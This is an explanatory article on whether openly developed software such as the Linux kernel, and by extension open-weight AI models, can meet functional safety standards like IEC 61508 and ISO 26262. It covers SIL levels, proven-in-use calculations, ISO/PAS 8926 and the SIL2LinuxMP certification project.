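# Can open collaborative development meet safety assurance standards for powerful AI?

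## What safety standards ask for and why open development fits them badly

Makers of cars, industrial machines, aircraft and medical devices use functional safety standards to show that the control systems in their products work reliably enough to protect people. The standards developed around companies that write a specification, build to it, keep records and take responsibility for the result. Open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, change and share, often comes from no single company. The best-known example is the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs on phones, servers and industrial controllers. Engineers have spent more than two decades trying to get it and similar software accepted in safety-related products.

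The same difficulty now arises with artificial intelligence. Several companies publish the trained parameters of their AI models for anyone to download and alter, while governments and developers increasingly expect evidence that a powerful model is safe. How much the experience with Linux helps depends on what the standards require and which of those requirements open development fails to meet.

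### From a hazard to a line in a software specification

Many safety standards derive from IEC 61508, published by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), including ISO 26262, which adapts it for road vehicles. In a basic guide to the standard, IEC (2004) defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of injury or damage to health, and functional safety as the part of safety that depends on a system operating correctly in response to its inputs. A sensor that cuts the power to an overheating motor is an example of functional safety. Heat-resistant insulation on the same motor protects against the same hazard but is not functional safety, because it doesn't respond to an input.

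*Past and Future*, a talk by Bulwahn, McGuire and Stewart on Linux in safety-critical systems, explains the idea with a robot that can hurt someone only if it leaves a marked area of the floor. The talk gives no figures, but plausible ones are easy to supply.

The hazard is that the robot crosses the line and strikes a passer-by. The engineers use this hazard to define a safety function, which states what the equipment must do to prevent the harm. Here, when the robot comes within half a metre of the line, the drive must shut off and the brakes must stop the robot before it crosses. A risk assessment then determines how dependable the function has to be, based on how badly the robot could injure someone and how often people walk past. IEC 61508 grades dependability in four safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 (the lowest) to SIL 4 (the highest). Suppose the function needs SIL 2, the level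 that IEC's guide gives to an interlock that must stop a rotating blade within a second once someone lifts its cover. According to a table from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, SIL 2 permits a function that has to act more than once a year at most one dangerous failure per million hours, which is about 114 years of continuous running.

If the robot moves at one metre per second, needs 20 centimetres to brake and measures its position to within 10 centimetres, then 20 centimetres of the half metre remain, which it covers in 200 milliseconds. If the position sensor and the brake relay take 50 milliseconds each, the software has 100 left. The software requirement is therefore that the steering application shall issue the stop command within 100 milliseconds of receiving a position at or past the inner line. This requirement also constrains everything the application runs on. The kernel must give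 the application processor time soon enough and keep other programs from overwriting its memory. Running this robot on Linux requires evidence of both properties at SIL 2.

A failure rate per hour makes sense for a relay, which wears out, but a software bug is present from the start and appears whenever the right conditions occur. For software, the SIL therefore sets how rigorous the work must be, and guidance from the British regulator HSE describes it in terms of methods and life-cycle measures. A shared operating system is also strongly affected by a rule in IEC's guide that when safety functions with different SILs run on one system without enough independence between them, the highest SIL applies to the whole system.

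Cars have their own scale, the automotive safety integrity levels (ASIL) A to D. According to Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs*, an engineer sets the level by judging the severity of the possible injury, the probability of exposure to the situation and the driver's ability to control it. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, gives the example of software that may lock the steering column only when the car is standing still, and rates the critical parts ASIL D. Software developed outside the ASIL scale is labelled QM, for quality management, and may not perform a safety function.

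### The safety case and the people who judge it

This reasoning has to be written down as an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case, a form that AI developers have since adopted. According to *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020), the argument under ISO 26262 has to establish that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence satisfies them. For the robot, the top claim might be that it does not leave the marked area in this hall, to SIL 2, at up to one metre per second and with a stated maximum load. Narrower claims support it: the hazard analysis is thorough, the brakes stop the robot within 20 centimetres, and the software meets its deadline. Each of these rests on something an outsider can check, such as brake measurements,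 timing tests or review records. The context is part of the argument, so if the owner polishes the floor, the brake measurements no longer support the claim.

Many manufacturers take their case to a certification body, an independent organisation, such as exida or one of the private German TÜV companies, that assesses products or processes against a standard. In exida's opinion, IEC 61508 makes a full safety case unavoidable because a manufacturer must show that it has met the objectives of every clause, and a certificate with a general statement of compliance does not show that.

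IEC 61508 and related standards require demonstrable compliance but leave certification optional, according to The 61508 Association's *CASS Accredited Certification*, which adds that no certification scheme is accepted globally and that the quality of certificates varies. In the car industry, according to ZVEI, colleagues review the documents, auditors check that the company follows its own processes, and an assessor with enough independence from the developers judges whether the product achieves functional safety. These assessors have no qualification scheme, and the industry relies on their experience and reputation. Acceptance therefore depends on convincing experienced people that the work meets the standard's objectives. This helps open-source software somewhat, because an assessor has some freedom to accept unfamiliar kinds of evidence.

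### Assessing a component before the product exists

The integrator, the organisation that builds components into a product and is responsible for the product's safety, rarely writes its own operating system. The supplier may not know whether the operating system will end up in a robot or a lift. The standards deal with this through the "element out of context", a component that its developer assesses before the final product is known, based on stated assumptions about that product. (ISO 26262 calls this a "safety element out of context".) Under ZVEI's guideline, the supplier writes down the safety requirements it expects future products to have, develops and verifies the component against them, and makes a safety case that the component meets them. It then writes a safety manual listing the "assumptions of use", which are the conditions the integrator must meet for the assessment to hold.

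A kernel supplier might state that its kernel starts the most urgent program within one millisecond, provided the robot's maker uses a named processor and loads only listed drivers. The maker has to check that one millisecond is fast enough and that the robot uses that processor and only those drivers. If an assumption fails, the maker either adds a safety measure or looks for a different component.

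The name misleads a little because, as Ahmann (2026) points out in *Open Source for Safety-Critical Systems*, a developer always assumes some context. Ahmann gives the example of Arm's Trusted Firmware, low-level code that can halt processors for security reasons. A kernel above such firmware could meet every requirement in its manual, and the robot might still brake too late. Similarly, HSE says that a quoted SIL for hardware or software is useful, but the integrator still has to confirm that the complete safety function reaches the level it needs.

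### What an assessor looks for in an open project

An assessor expects a component to come with a specification, a controlled development process, an identified version, change control, competent staff and an organisation that is accountable for the result. Open projects do much better on some of these than on others.

Open projects usually fall furthest short on the specification. Stewart (2026), in *Approaches on Assessing Safe Usage of Linux*, lists what the standards call for: the intended use, instructions for integration, requirements for normal operation and for failure, the behaviour when memory or processor time runs short, and test results that cover the requirements. A typical open project has source code, user documentation, tests and years of public discussion about what the code should do. Without requirements, even excellent tests show only that the code does what somebody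 thought to check. *Biting the CHERI bullet* (2025), a study of a processor security technology in defence, found that open-source dependencies lacked requirements, architectural models and verification plans, a gap it calls prohibitive under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. Linux developers have begun to work on this. After a session at a 2024 kernel developers' conference, a group in ELISA, the Linux Foundation's project for safety-critical uses of Linux, set out to create a template for testable kernel requirements. According to Stewart, the group was still prototyping in 2025.

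The standards are built around the V-model, in which engineers refine requirements into architecture, design and code, then test each stage against its description in reverse order. Open-source developers mostly start from code and rely instead on public review by maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts. exida (2026) acknowledges that the V-model often conflicts with this way of working, and proposes a tailored assessment up to SIL 2 and ASIL B. Schlosser, Kirchmaier and colleagues (2024) describe a stronger conflict in *Fitting Automotive Quality and Safety Expectations to Free and Open Source Software*. The car industry's usual model for assessing development processes, ASPICE, assumes that one organisation performs and controls the development, whereas open-source quality comes from the contributions of a community that no single entity controls. They argue that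 applying ASPICE's low-level software processes to Linux would be meaningless as well as too expensive. They work for Elektrobit, which sells a Linux distribution with liability included and so stands to gain from this argument. However, the Eclipse Foundation, which is on the open-source side, largely agrees. Its *Introducing the Development Process for Safety Critical Applications* says that clean code, documentation and tested changes are good practice but still fall short of what the car industry demands.

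Bulwahn and colleagues are more hopeful. They argue that the kernel community has repeatedly found and repaired weaknesses in its own process over more than 27 years, and that the record of this can indicate that selected parts of Linux meet the objectives of SIL 2. The disagreement is partly about what a process requirement is for. An assessor who wants someone to have been in charge won't accept public history as a substitute, however long it is. But if the assessor cares about what being in charge was supposed to achieve, such as reviewed changes and errors found and corrected, a good part of the evidence may already exist, though only for the parts and properties that someone has examined.

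Open projects can easily identify a version. Stewart notes that a hash from the version-control tool, which works as a fingerprint of the source code, is enough. An assessor also wants the build configuration, the tool versions and the exact hardware. The integrator has to record these because the integrator chooses them.

Controlling changes is harder, mainly because there are so many. Stewart's figures for Linux 6.13 show that 2,001 contributors from 210 organisations made about 13,000 changes in 63 days, or 8.6 an hour. The public history records each change and who accepted it, but generally doesn't link the change to a safety requirement. After a bug fix, an engineer working to the standards has to find every requirement that the altered file serves, rerun the tests and sometimes write a new requirement. An integrator can avoid most of this work by freezing one version, but a connected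 product needs security fixes, and each relevant fix means reviewing the safety evidence again.

Kernel maintainers probably know their code better than any assessor will, but the standards also call for training in safety engineering, and increasingly so. The third edition of IEC 61508's general requirements, on which voting closed on 13 November 2026, contains more detailed rules on competence, according to IEC (2026). Nobody can order volunteers onto a course, and Ahmann lists the difficulty of training and directing developers among the common objections to open source. The objection doesn't apply to every project, however. Slides from ELISA (2025) mention contributors to the open projects Xen and Zephyr who have been trained in safety-related coding rules or in IEC 61508 itself. Eclipse S-CORE's *Safety Management Guideline*, written for an open car-software platform, provides for choosing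 the developers with write access partly for their safety experience.

The remaining requirement is an organisation that answers for the result. Linux is licensed under version 2 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License*, whose preamble states that "there is no warranty for this free software". Ahmann notes that a commercial provider may be liable where a community is not. Bulwahn and colleagues warn that collaborating on Linux cannot relieve companies of their legal obligations. Responsibility therefore falls on the integrator, who had little say in how the component was developed. The standards do have routes for accepting software that was not built to meet them, but someone still has to assemble the evidence and sign it.

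### Open source, open weights and fully open models

The word "open" can mean several things when applied to AI models. Open-source software comes with its source code, so anyone can inspect and rebuild the program. An open-weight model comes with its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour, but often without the training data or code. People who download it can run it and train it further, but they cannot repeat the original training or find out exactly what went into it. In this respect, open weights are more like a finished program than its source code, though they are much easier to modify than a finished program. A fully open model also comes with its training data, training code and documentation, so an outsider with enough computing power could try to reproduce it.

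An assessor can fingerprint a file of weights as easily as a kernel release, but can inspect the development process only if the model is fully open or the developer shares its records privately. Neither an open-weight release nor a fully open one fills the gap in the specification, because developers train a model on examples instead of writing down what it should do for each input, and an assessor cannot simply read its parameters like a program's code.

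Openness in this sense also has little to do with how many people developed the model. A single institute can train a fully open model in private and publish everything at the end.

### No one accountable, or no control after release

Linux has many developers, none of whom is responsible for the whole system. This is a serious gap, but a company can fill it by picking one version, writing the missing requirements, running the tests and taking responsibility for the result. The component then stays as the assessor saw it until the robot's maker decides to change it. The maker controls what runs on its robot and has to answer for an accident.

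An open-weight model from a single company has a different weakness, which is that the company loses control of the model on release. The company knows who trained the model and on what, holds the test results, and can take responsibility for a safety case. But anyone with a copy can carry out adversarial fine-tuning, which is further training meant to remove the model's safeguards or add harmful capability, and the company can't recall the copy or force an update onto it. Assumptions of use also become much less effective. A robot maker checks a kernel supplier's assumptions because it wants a safe robot, but someone who wants a model without safeguards will break the developer's assumptions on purpose.

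Anyone may modify Linux too. The Free Software Foundation's licence requires that people who receive a modified copy be told it is not the original, so that other people's mistakes do not damage the original authors' reputations. This is mostly adequate for a kernel, because a bad modification mainly endangers the product that uses it, and that product has a maker who is responsible for it. A modified AI model can injure people who have no connection with either the developer or the person who changed it, and the abilities it uses may come from the developer's own training.

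Functional safety standards offer little help with deliberate misuse. According to IEC's 2004 guide, IEC 61508 does not cover precautions against unauthorised people damaging a system's functional safety. The standard's third edition requires engineers to consider malicious acts in the hazard and risk analysis, but refers them to separate security standards for anything further.

Most leading open-weight models, including those of DeepSeek and Alibaba, come from single companies, so the main problem is that the developer loses control of the model after release. Finding someone at the company to sign the safety case is comparatively easy. It is harder to state a context in which the case's claims hold, because that context includes copies the company will never see. If hobbyists merge several modified models and post the result online, both problems can arise, because no one may be responsible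 for the new model and no one can withdraw it.

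## How standards accept software that was not built to them

A manufacturer may base a safety function on software written for another purpose. IEC 61508-3, the software part of IEC 61508, provides three ways to justify this. Route 1S applies if the developers followed the standard, for instance in an earlier product. Route 2S, known as proven in use, relies on recorded operating history instead of development records. Under Route 3S, an assessor judges whether other evidence makes up for development that did not comply with the standard.

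The component needs a safety manual on every route. According to The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for assessors, the manual has to identify the exact release and its configuration, the hardware it runs on, its unresolved faults and the rules the integrator must follow. The evidence for these statements can come from the supplier's records, or the integrator can create it. The second option is essential for open projects because they often have no supplier in the usual sense.

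Route 1S requires the complete development record that the standard prescribes for the relevant SIL. If the component already has a certificate, the assessor checks that it covers the same release, configuration, hardware and build tools. OSADL, a cooperative of industrial companies that use open-source software, ruled this route out for Linux. OSADL's *Safety Critical Linux* explains that compliant development has to cover everything from the design and the first line of code to the final build, and that open-source developers don't work this way. Later work can't change how the existing code was developed.

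### Proven in use

Many people's first argument for Linux is that it already runs almost everywhere. That argument falls under Route 2S, and a short calculation shows how much operating history the argument needs.

Suppose a component's dangerous failures are independent and occur at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is then e^(−λT). If λ were 3/T, this probability would be e^(−3), or about 5%, so after T hours without a dangerous failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/T. At SIL 2, the robot's stopping function may fail dangerously at most once per million hours, so showing this with 95% confidence takes about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure. One robot would need 342 years, but 10,000 robots would need only 300 hours each, or less than two weeks.

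Each step up the SIL scale multiplies the required hours by ten, so SIL 3 requires 30 million and SIL 4 requires 300 million. One dangerous failure during those hours raises the SIL 2 figure from 3 million to about 4.7 million. The limit on dangerous failures also covers the whole safety function, including the sensor and the brake. If the engineers allot a tenth of that limit to the kernel, the kernel needs 30 million hours at SIL 2.

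These hours count only if somebody would have noticed a failure. If users report one failure in three, T hours with no reported failures give an upper bound on the failure rate of 9/T instead of 3/T. The 61508 Association therefore expects a database of reported faults, a justified estimate of how many went unreported, and a fault density that falls over time. It also expects an auditable count of running copies. Traceable licence sales or downloads qualify, but untraceable blocks of licences do not, because there is no evidence that anyone uses them. Anyone can copy Linux without telling anybody, so no such count exists for Linux as a whole, although a manufacturer can count its own devices.

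The calculation also assumes that the failure rate stays the same, so a new version restarts the count. A patch to the kernel's scheduler, the code that decides which program runs next, might introduce a fault that stops the robot from braking on the patch's first day in use, and three million hours on the old version would be no evidence against that. OSADL holds that changing even a slight detail of the hardware or software means collecting the data again. The 61508 Association is a little more lenient and lets a manufacturer combine an unbroken series of releases if the manufacturer can justify numerically that they amount to one. That would be hard for a kernel with about 13,000 changes per release.

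A large fleet could still collect 3 million hours on one version quickly, but it would have to do so before any safety function depended on that version. The manufacturer would then have to keep using that version while security fixes accumulated upstream.

Hours under a different use don't count either, because a fault appears only under the conditions that trigger it. Suppose the 3 million hours come from warehouse robots that had to make an emergency stop once every 1,000 hours. The record contains only 3,000 stops. If all of them worked, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or one failure per 1,000 stops. On this evidence, a robot in a busy hall that has to make an emergency stop once an hour could fail once every 1,000 hours, a thousand times the failure rate that SIL 2 allows.

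Some faults never show up in the earlier use. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds overflows after 49.7 days. Ticket machines that restart every night never reach that point, however many there are, but a robot that runs continuously reaches it within two months.

IEC tightened the rules for this reason. IEC 61508-3 originally took its proven-in-use requirements from a part of the standard that excludes software. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC TS 61508-3-1, 2016), a technical specification, supplied separate requirements for software and limited them to SIL 1 and SIL 2. The manufacturer must document every combination of input data, execution order and timing that will occur in the intended use. It must also show that each combination occurred in the previous use with the same relative frequency, on identical hardware and with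 an identical pattern of demands. IEC adds that hidden internal states can make software behave differently even when all of this matches, and that the demonstration could be difficult where the inputs include analogue data or a clock signal. Both problems apply to an operating system, which has many hidden states and depends on a clock.

The specification also requires a description of the component, and that description must meet the standard's ordinary rules for software requirements. An open project that lacks a specification therefore still needs one for its software to qualify as proven in use.

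*Linux for Safety Critical Systems in IEC 61508 Context* argues that operating hours alone cannot support even SIL 1 for Linux. Mc Guire wrote it as OSADL's safety coordinator, when Linux was in its 2.6 series, and thinks the proven-in-use rule suits simple hardware but not software as configurable as the kernel. OSADL also rejects the idea that wide use makes Linux safe, and the same objection would apply to a widely used AI model. OSADL points out that proven in use is about as expensive and slow for conventional software as for open source, so the difficulty does not come from prejudice against open development.

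The third edition of IEC 61508-3, which is still in development, moves the 2016 requirements into the main text, according to IEC (2026). It also covers the two highest grades of systematic capability, the standard's measure of confidence that a component is free enough from design faults for a given SIL. That would in theory open a route to higher levels, but the count would still restart with each version.

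### Assessing development that did not comply

With Routes 1S and 2S closed, OSADL chose what it calls "compliant non-compliant development", which corresponds to Route 3S. In the first phase, engineers collect arguments that the actual development process was in some respects equivalent to a compliant one, and devise methods to cover the gaps where it was not. In the second, they apply both to specified hardware and software, and add tests where the evidence is still too weak. OSADL's SIL2LinuxMP project set out to take this route with the kernel and a few programs around it.

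Route 3S is not a lighter standard of proof. The 61508 Association expects a full requirements specification for the component in its new application, as precise as for any other safety software at that level. It also expects:

- a design specification precise enough to check against those requirements;
- documented reviews and tests that cover all parts of the code;
- an analysis of every credible way the component can fail, with a countermeasure for each;
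- proof that functions the product doesn't need cannot disturb the ones it does.

Engineers can meet the last of these by removing the unneeded functions, disabling them, walling them off or testing extensively for interference.

Route 1S would have produced much of this too, but here someone other than the original developers may produce it, years after they wrote the code. The job is manageable for a small library, but reviewing all the code in Linux is daunting, and the best way to make it feasible is to leave most of the kernel out of the build. Mc Guire noted that Linux appeared to be two orders of magnitude larger than the 30,000-line commercial kernel in an IEC 61508 example, but argued that the part used in a real configuration is much closer to the example. Mc Guire also insisted that companies should not underestimate the work of justifying the kernel's size and complexity.

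A manufacturer can combine the routes. In the 61508 Association's example, an older release with a good operating record serves as the baseline under Route 2S, Route 3S covers the changes between that release and the current one, and all later work follows Route 1S. This suits a company that takes over a component and maintains it alone, but it suits Linux less well because the upstream developers will not switch to Route 1S. A company could follow it only on its own fork, and Mc Guire warns that the fork would lose the proven-in-use argument.

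### The car industry's rules for complex software

ISO 26262 has for years had its own procedure for accepting existing software, the qualification of software components in clause 12 of part 8. The manufacturer specifies what the component must do, including under abnormal conditions, then tests it against those requirements and shows that it has no known errors that could violate a safety requirement. At ASIL D, the manufacturer must also measure how much of the code the tests exercise. The qualification holds only while the component remains unchanged.

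This works for a mathematical library, because a tester can describe its behaviour and check most of it, but it works poorly for an operating system, whose behaviour depends on timing and on everything else that is running. Red Hat's *How can we make Linux functionally safe automotive* says the standard dates from a time when cars used closed control units with a predictable output for each input, and that it lacked support for complex existing systems such as Linux. Red Hat sells Linux and helped to draft the remedy, ISO-PAS 8926, so it had an interest in the outcome. Experts worked on the draft for about two years before ISO approved it, according to ELISA's *ISO-PAS 8926 Overview and ISO 26262 3rd ed. Activity Planning (Video)* (2023).

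The result is ISO/PAS 8926, *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Use of pre-existing software architectural elements* (2024). Engineers using it first classify the component by two kinds of uncertainty, provenance and complexity. Provenance is how likely the development process was to leave design faults behind. The grade is P1 if the developers followed a recognised software or safety standard, P2 if they did not fully do so but the gaps are acceptable or the manufacturer can mitigate them, and P3 otherwise. Complexity is how hard such faults would be to find. Engineers may count lines of code or independent paths through the program, or judge it qualitatively. The grade is C1 if no measure indicates high complexity, C2 if complexity is high but acceptable or manageable, and C3 otherwise.

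| | P1: recognised process | P2: acceptable gaps | P3: other |
|---|---|---|---|
| **C1: not highly complex** | Class I | Class I | Class II |
| **C2: complex but acceptable** | Class II | Class II | Class II |
| **C3: other** | Class II | Class II | Not recommended |

Class I components follow clause 12. Class II components need safety activities that the manufacturer plans case by case. Good development evidence may move a P1, C2 component into Class I. A P2, C1 component moves into Class II if its gaps call for extra safety activities.

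Linux is very unlikely to reach P1 or C1. It falls in Class II if the manufacturer can defend P2 or C2, and otherwise in the combination of grades that ISO does not recommend. Both grades refer to the risk in the particular product, so two companies could grade the same kernel differently and both be right. This flexibility makes it possible to accept Linux, but it also leaves much to the graders' judgement, which is presumably why ISO requires a documented rationale for each grade.

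Engineers do an impact analysis along with the grading. For a dashboard computer that runs Linux and has to show a warning when the brakes fail, they record the ASIL of that requirement, the kernel's interfaces, the processor, the timing and the configuration. They then work out what the warning needs from the kernel, for example that the display program gets processor time soon enough and that no other program overwrites its memory, and check whether the kernel provides it. They review the existing documentation to see how much of it they can use as evidence. They leave kernel code that the dashboard doesn't need, such as the Bluetooth code, out of the build or, if they can't, verify that it does not interfere, for instance by tracing which functions call which.

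Class II components also need a suitability evaluation. If the available design documents lack the detail needed to judge what the component will do in the product, the manufacturer has to fill this specification gap by working backwards from the code to analyse the component's architecture and identify its parts. For the dashboard, these might be the scheduler, the memory manager and the display driver. The manufacturer then has to verify the component in the planned use. Separate rules cover later changes to its design.

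ISO also has the manufacturer determine whether the component needs external safety mechanisms, which detect and control its failures. A small separate chip could read the dashboard image back from the screen and compare it with what the screen should show. If the warning is missing, the chip sounds a buzzer. The kernel can then crash without creating a hazard, as long as the chip detects the failure in time. Most of the safety requirement therefore moves from millions of lines of Linux to a few thousand lines on the chip, which a team can develop to the full standard.

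This is probably the most practical way to use software that nobody can fully analyse, but it works only if the chip does not depend on the kernel it is checking and there is something safe to do when it finds a fault. The second condition is easier to meet for a dashboard, which can fall back on a buzzer, than for a steering system, which can't simply switch itself off at motorway speed.

### Medical devices and aircraft

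The medical software standard, IEC 62304, uses "software of unknown provenance" for generally available software that nobody developed for a medical device, and for older software without adequate development records. Linux falls under the first description. The device maker must record the component's name, manufacturer and version. If a software failure could injure someone, the maker must also specify what the component has to do and what hardware and software it needs, review its published list of known faults, and consider in the risk analysis what happens if it fails.

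The maker does not have to reconstruct the component's history or assess its development process. This approach focuses less on the component's past than ISO/PAS 8926 does, and more on the consequences if the component fails in the device. It also suits open projects, which tend to publish their faults more freely than commercial suppliers do.

The aviation software standard DO-178C has rules for "previously developed software", which includes commercial products as well as code from an earlier aircraft. A company that reuses such software has to check whether a failure would be more serious in the new aircraft, and repeat some of the verification if the processor or the compiler has changed. If the old records don't meet the objectives for the new use, the company must fill the gaps. It may reconstruct missing requirements and design documents from the code, or propose service history instead,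 but the aviation authority has to agree that the history is relevant and the fault reports are reliable.

For the most critical software, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change that decision's outcome by itself. Code from an earlier aircraft usually comes with most of these records, but an open-source component has few of them, which is why the defence study of CHERI found the gap prohibitive.

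### A fixed version, a defined use and an integrator

These rules differ widely in how much evidence they require, but they all tie it to a version of the component. ISO limits its classification to a specific version and configuration, a proven-in-use count applies to one release or a justified series, and a medical device maker reviews the fault list for the version in the device. Someone must also define how the component will be used before the evidence counts. An assessor can accept at most that a particular build of Linux, on a particular processor, does what a particular product needs from it, not that Linux is safe in general.

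None of the rules requires the original developers to take part, so software from an open project with no accountable organisation can qualify under the standards if an integrator assembles the evidence and takes responsibility for the result. According to *OSS for Safety Critical Systems* (Ahmann, 2026), open projects today use Route 3S, clause 12 (for less complex software) and ISO/PAS 8926.

The integrator must also keep the evidence up to date, since ISO requires this of the manufacturer as part of the safety case. This is a lot of work for a single company, but OSADL observed that much of the paperwork on whether the kernel's development process is equivalent to a compliant one would be the same for any Linux-based product. It invited companies to share the work.

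## Joint industry projects to qualify Linux and Zephyr

When OSADL invited companies to share the work of qualifying Linux, it could already cite an encouraging British study, commissioned by HSE and co-sponsored by the defence ministry and the Civil Aviation Authority. In *Preliminary assessment of Linux for safety related systems*, Pierce (2002) judged that an unmodified Linux 2.4 was broadly acceptable for many uses at SIL 1 and SIL 2, that SIL 3 might be possible with more testing and analysis, and that SIL 4 was out of reach. These were Pierce's opinions and not HSE policy.

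### The 2002 study for HSE

Pierce set three criteria for an operating system: designers must know its behaviour precisely enough, that behaviour must suit the application, and failures must be rare enough. Only the product's maker can determine whether the behaviour suits the application, but a certification project could address the other two criteria once for all makers.

Pierce had little evidence on failures. Experience at his firm suggested more than 30,000 hours between failures, perhaps approaching 50,000, but SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. Pierce therefore used a model from the consultancy Adelard that requires only the number of remaining faults and the hours of use so far.

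Such a model supposes that a fault causes failures at a rate of λ per hour and that developers remove it the first time it causes one. The probability that the fault is still there after T hours is e^(−λT), so on average it adds λe^(−λT) to the failure rate. This is small if the fault causes failures often, because someone will have found it, and also if it rarely causes them. The worst case is λ = 1/T, where the fault adds 1/(eT), so N faults together add at most N/(eT). Pierce assumed 100 faults and 20,000 users over one year. If their computers ran continuously, that is 175 million hours, and the bound is one failure in about 4.8 million hours, which is within the range for SIL 2.

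The result depends on the assumption that somebody notices and repairs every fault the first time it causes a failure. It would also fail IEC's later "proven in use" rules because it includes no record of how the earlier users ran Linux.

For SIL 3, Pierce proposed writing a single specification of what Linux does, building a test suite traceable to it, measuring how much of the code the tests cover, and having engineers inspect the riskiest parts by hand. All of this work would be public. Pierce roughly estimated that it would take six to eight person-years, or up to two years for a team of four or five. That now looks very optimistic, because later projects aimed for a lower integrity level and worked for longer without finishing.

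### SIL2LinuxMP

OSADL had run a working group on safety-critical Linux since 2007, and in July 2012 it launched a certification project, SIL2LinuxMP. *OSADL SIL2LinuxMP successfully kicked off* (Mc Guire, 2012) describes the goal as a Linux platform certified to SIL 2 on an ordinary dual-core board, for use in robots, mobile controllers and injection moulding machines. TÜV Rheinland was to validate the platform by mid-2014, and participating companies would receive a "certification data package" to help them certify their own products.

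The work started late, in 2015 according to Bulwahn and colleagues, which is also the year of the first workshops that OSADL lists. Much of the delay was probably because OSADL would not start until enough companies had signed a letter of intent. The scope stayed small. OSADL's *SIL2LinuxMP* lists a boot loader, the kernel, a basic file system, the C library through which programs call the kernel, and a few utilities. Product makers were responsible for their own applications.

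Bulwahn and colleagues name five companies as full members at one time or another, including BMW Car IT, Intel and the robot maker KUKA. Full members could set requirements for the hardware and the kernel's configuration. Eleven more companies, among them Bosch, Hitachi and Renesas, joined as reviewing members, who followed the work and could use the results later. Four academics, three experts from TÜV Rheinland and one from TÜV Süd also took part. The core working team was four people from the company OpenTech.

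SIL2LinuxMP also chose the hardest of the three designs listed in *rsc's Diary* (rsc, 2017), an outside developer's account of a talk by Bulwahn. In the first, a small piece of safety hardware checks Linux's output. In the second, a hypervisor (a layer of software beneath the operating system) keeps Linux away from the critical functions. In the third, which the project pursued, the Linux kernel itself separates critical programs from the rest, so the project had to make a safety claim for parts of the kernel. Bulwahn reported that half the audience left the room when he presented this to safety engineers.

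To support the claim through Route 3S, the project tried to show that the kernel's development process was equivalent in important respects to a compliant one. A contributor must post each change to a public mailing list before it can enter the official version. According to *The Sound of Silence* (2020), new features enter during a two-week window, followed by two months of stabilisation. Maintainers first combine their changes in a shared test version called linux-next. Anyone who adds code to linux-next receives a standard message, reproduced in Mc Guire's *Discussion of Statistical Methods for SIL2LinuxMP* (2016). The message requires them to have posted the changes to the relevant list, reviewed them and tested them successfully.

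The SIL2LinuxMP project planned to use data to show that developers follow these steps. Mc Guire (2014), in *OSADL SIL2LinuxMP*, called the kernel's process "rigorous and robust" and did not consider the project high-risk.

The project ended without a certified system. In their 2018 retrospective, Bulwahn and colleagues say it defined a route to compliance, which a safety authority reviewed, and produced first versions of several methods and tools. One tool identifies which kernel configuration options a patch affects, so that engineers can ignore patches to code they don't use. The participants also held eight three-day workshops, which Bulwahn and colleagues list among the things that went well.

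Most of the reasons the retrospective gives for the shortfall are organisational. OSADL had set the project up as research rather than as a collaboration, and open collaboration on functional safety never got going. Participants underestimated how hard the subject is for software engineers and misunderstood the project's educational purpose. No suitable shared hardware with open documentation was available. Members who had taken little part found the results difficult to use. This matters for any consortium because a company can make only limited use of a safety argument that its engineers don't understand.

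The technical argument was also unfinished. In 2016 Mc Guire still had no working method for estimating undiscovered bugs and had not analysed what would trigger the known ones. Looking back after eight years, Bulwahn reported in *Certifying Linux* that the field had attracted more experts and commercial attention but remained challenging.

### Does the kernel's history show a sound process?

A written rule is weak evidence if developers ignore it. FOSDEM's *Analyzing the Software Development Life-Cycle using Data-Mining Techniques* describes proving that Linux follows its own process as one of the project's major challenges for certification. This is hard partly because a maintainer who accepts a patch from a mailing list may edit it, combine it with another or rewrite its description, which breaks the link between the email and the final change.

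*The List is the Process* (Ramsauer, Lohmann and Mauerer, 2019) describes a program that restores the link between emailed patches and the final changes to the code. The program compares the descriptions and code of two patches and gives the pair a similarity score between 0 and 1. It connects every pair above a threshold, so drafts of a patch and the final change end up in one group. A change whose group contains no email may have bypassed the public lists. An assessor can therefore check a rule across hundreds of thousands of changes, too many to check by hand.

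However, an email proves only that someone posted the patch, not that anyone read it closely. The kernel has more than 200 mailing lists, which together receive a message every 20 seconds on average. Developers also keep some changes off the lists on purpose. *The Sound of Silence* describes a search for patches that seemed to have received too little public attention, since these can reveal security flaws that developers are repairing in secret. Secrecy makes sense while attackers could still use the flaw, but the assessor then needs some other record of the review.

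Maintainers are another weak point, because they can apply patches directly to their own part of the kernel. *Linux Kernel Maintainer Statistics* repeats its author's earlier charge that the people in power don't hold themselves to the same code review rules as everyone else. This would worry a safety assessor more than an occasional missing email, since much of a review's value comes from the reviewer being independent of the code's author.

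Even Bulwahn has defended the process more cautiously than Mc Guire did. In *The list is our process* (2019), Ramsauer, Mauerer and Bulwahn write that kernel development is far from random and can meet the highest quality standards, but does not follow the strict patterns usual in safety-critical work.

### What the bug fixes show

Mc Guire's team instead looked at how many bugs the process lets through. After each major kernel release, maintainers publish numbered updates that should contain only fixes, so the updates serve as a record of the faults found. The team counted 1,643 fixes between version 4.4 and its thirteenth update. Only about 9% of them, or some 145 bugs, touched code in a minimal configuration for an Intel i7 processor, so leaving out unneeded code had removed about nine-tenths of the known bugs.

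The team next tried to find out how many of the 145 bugs mattered for safety. Of 25 that it analysed in detail, one was potentially safety-related. Mc Guire considered this too little for an estimate, and a calculation supports this. If the 25 were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.1% to 20%, or between zero and about 30 of the 145 bugs.

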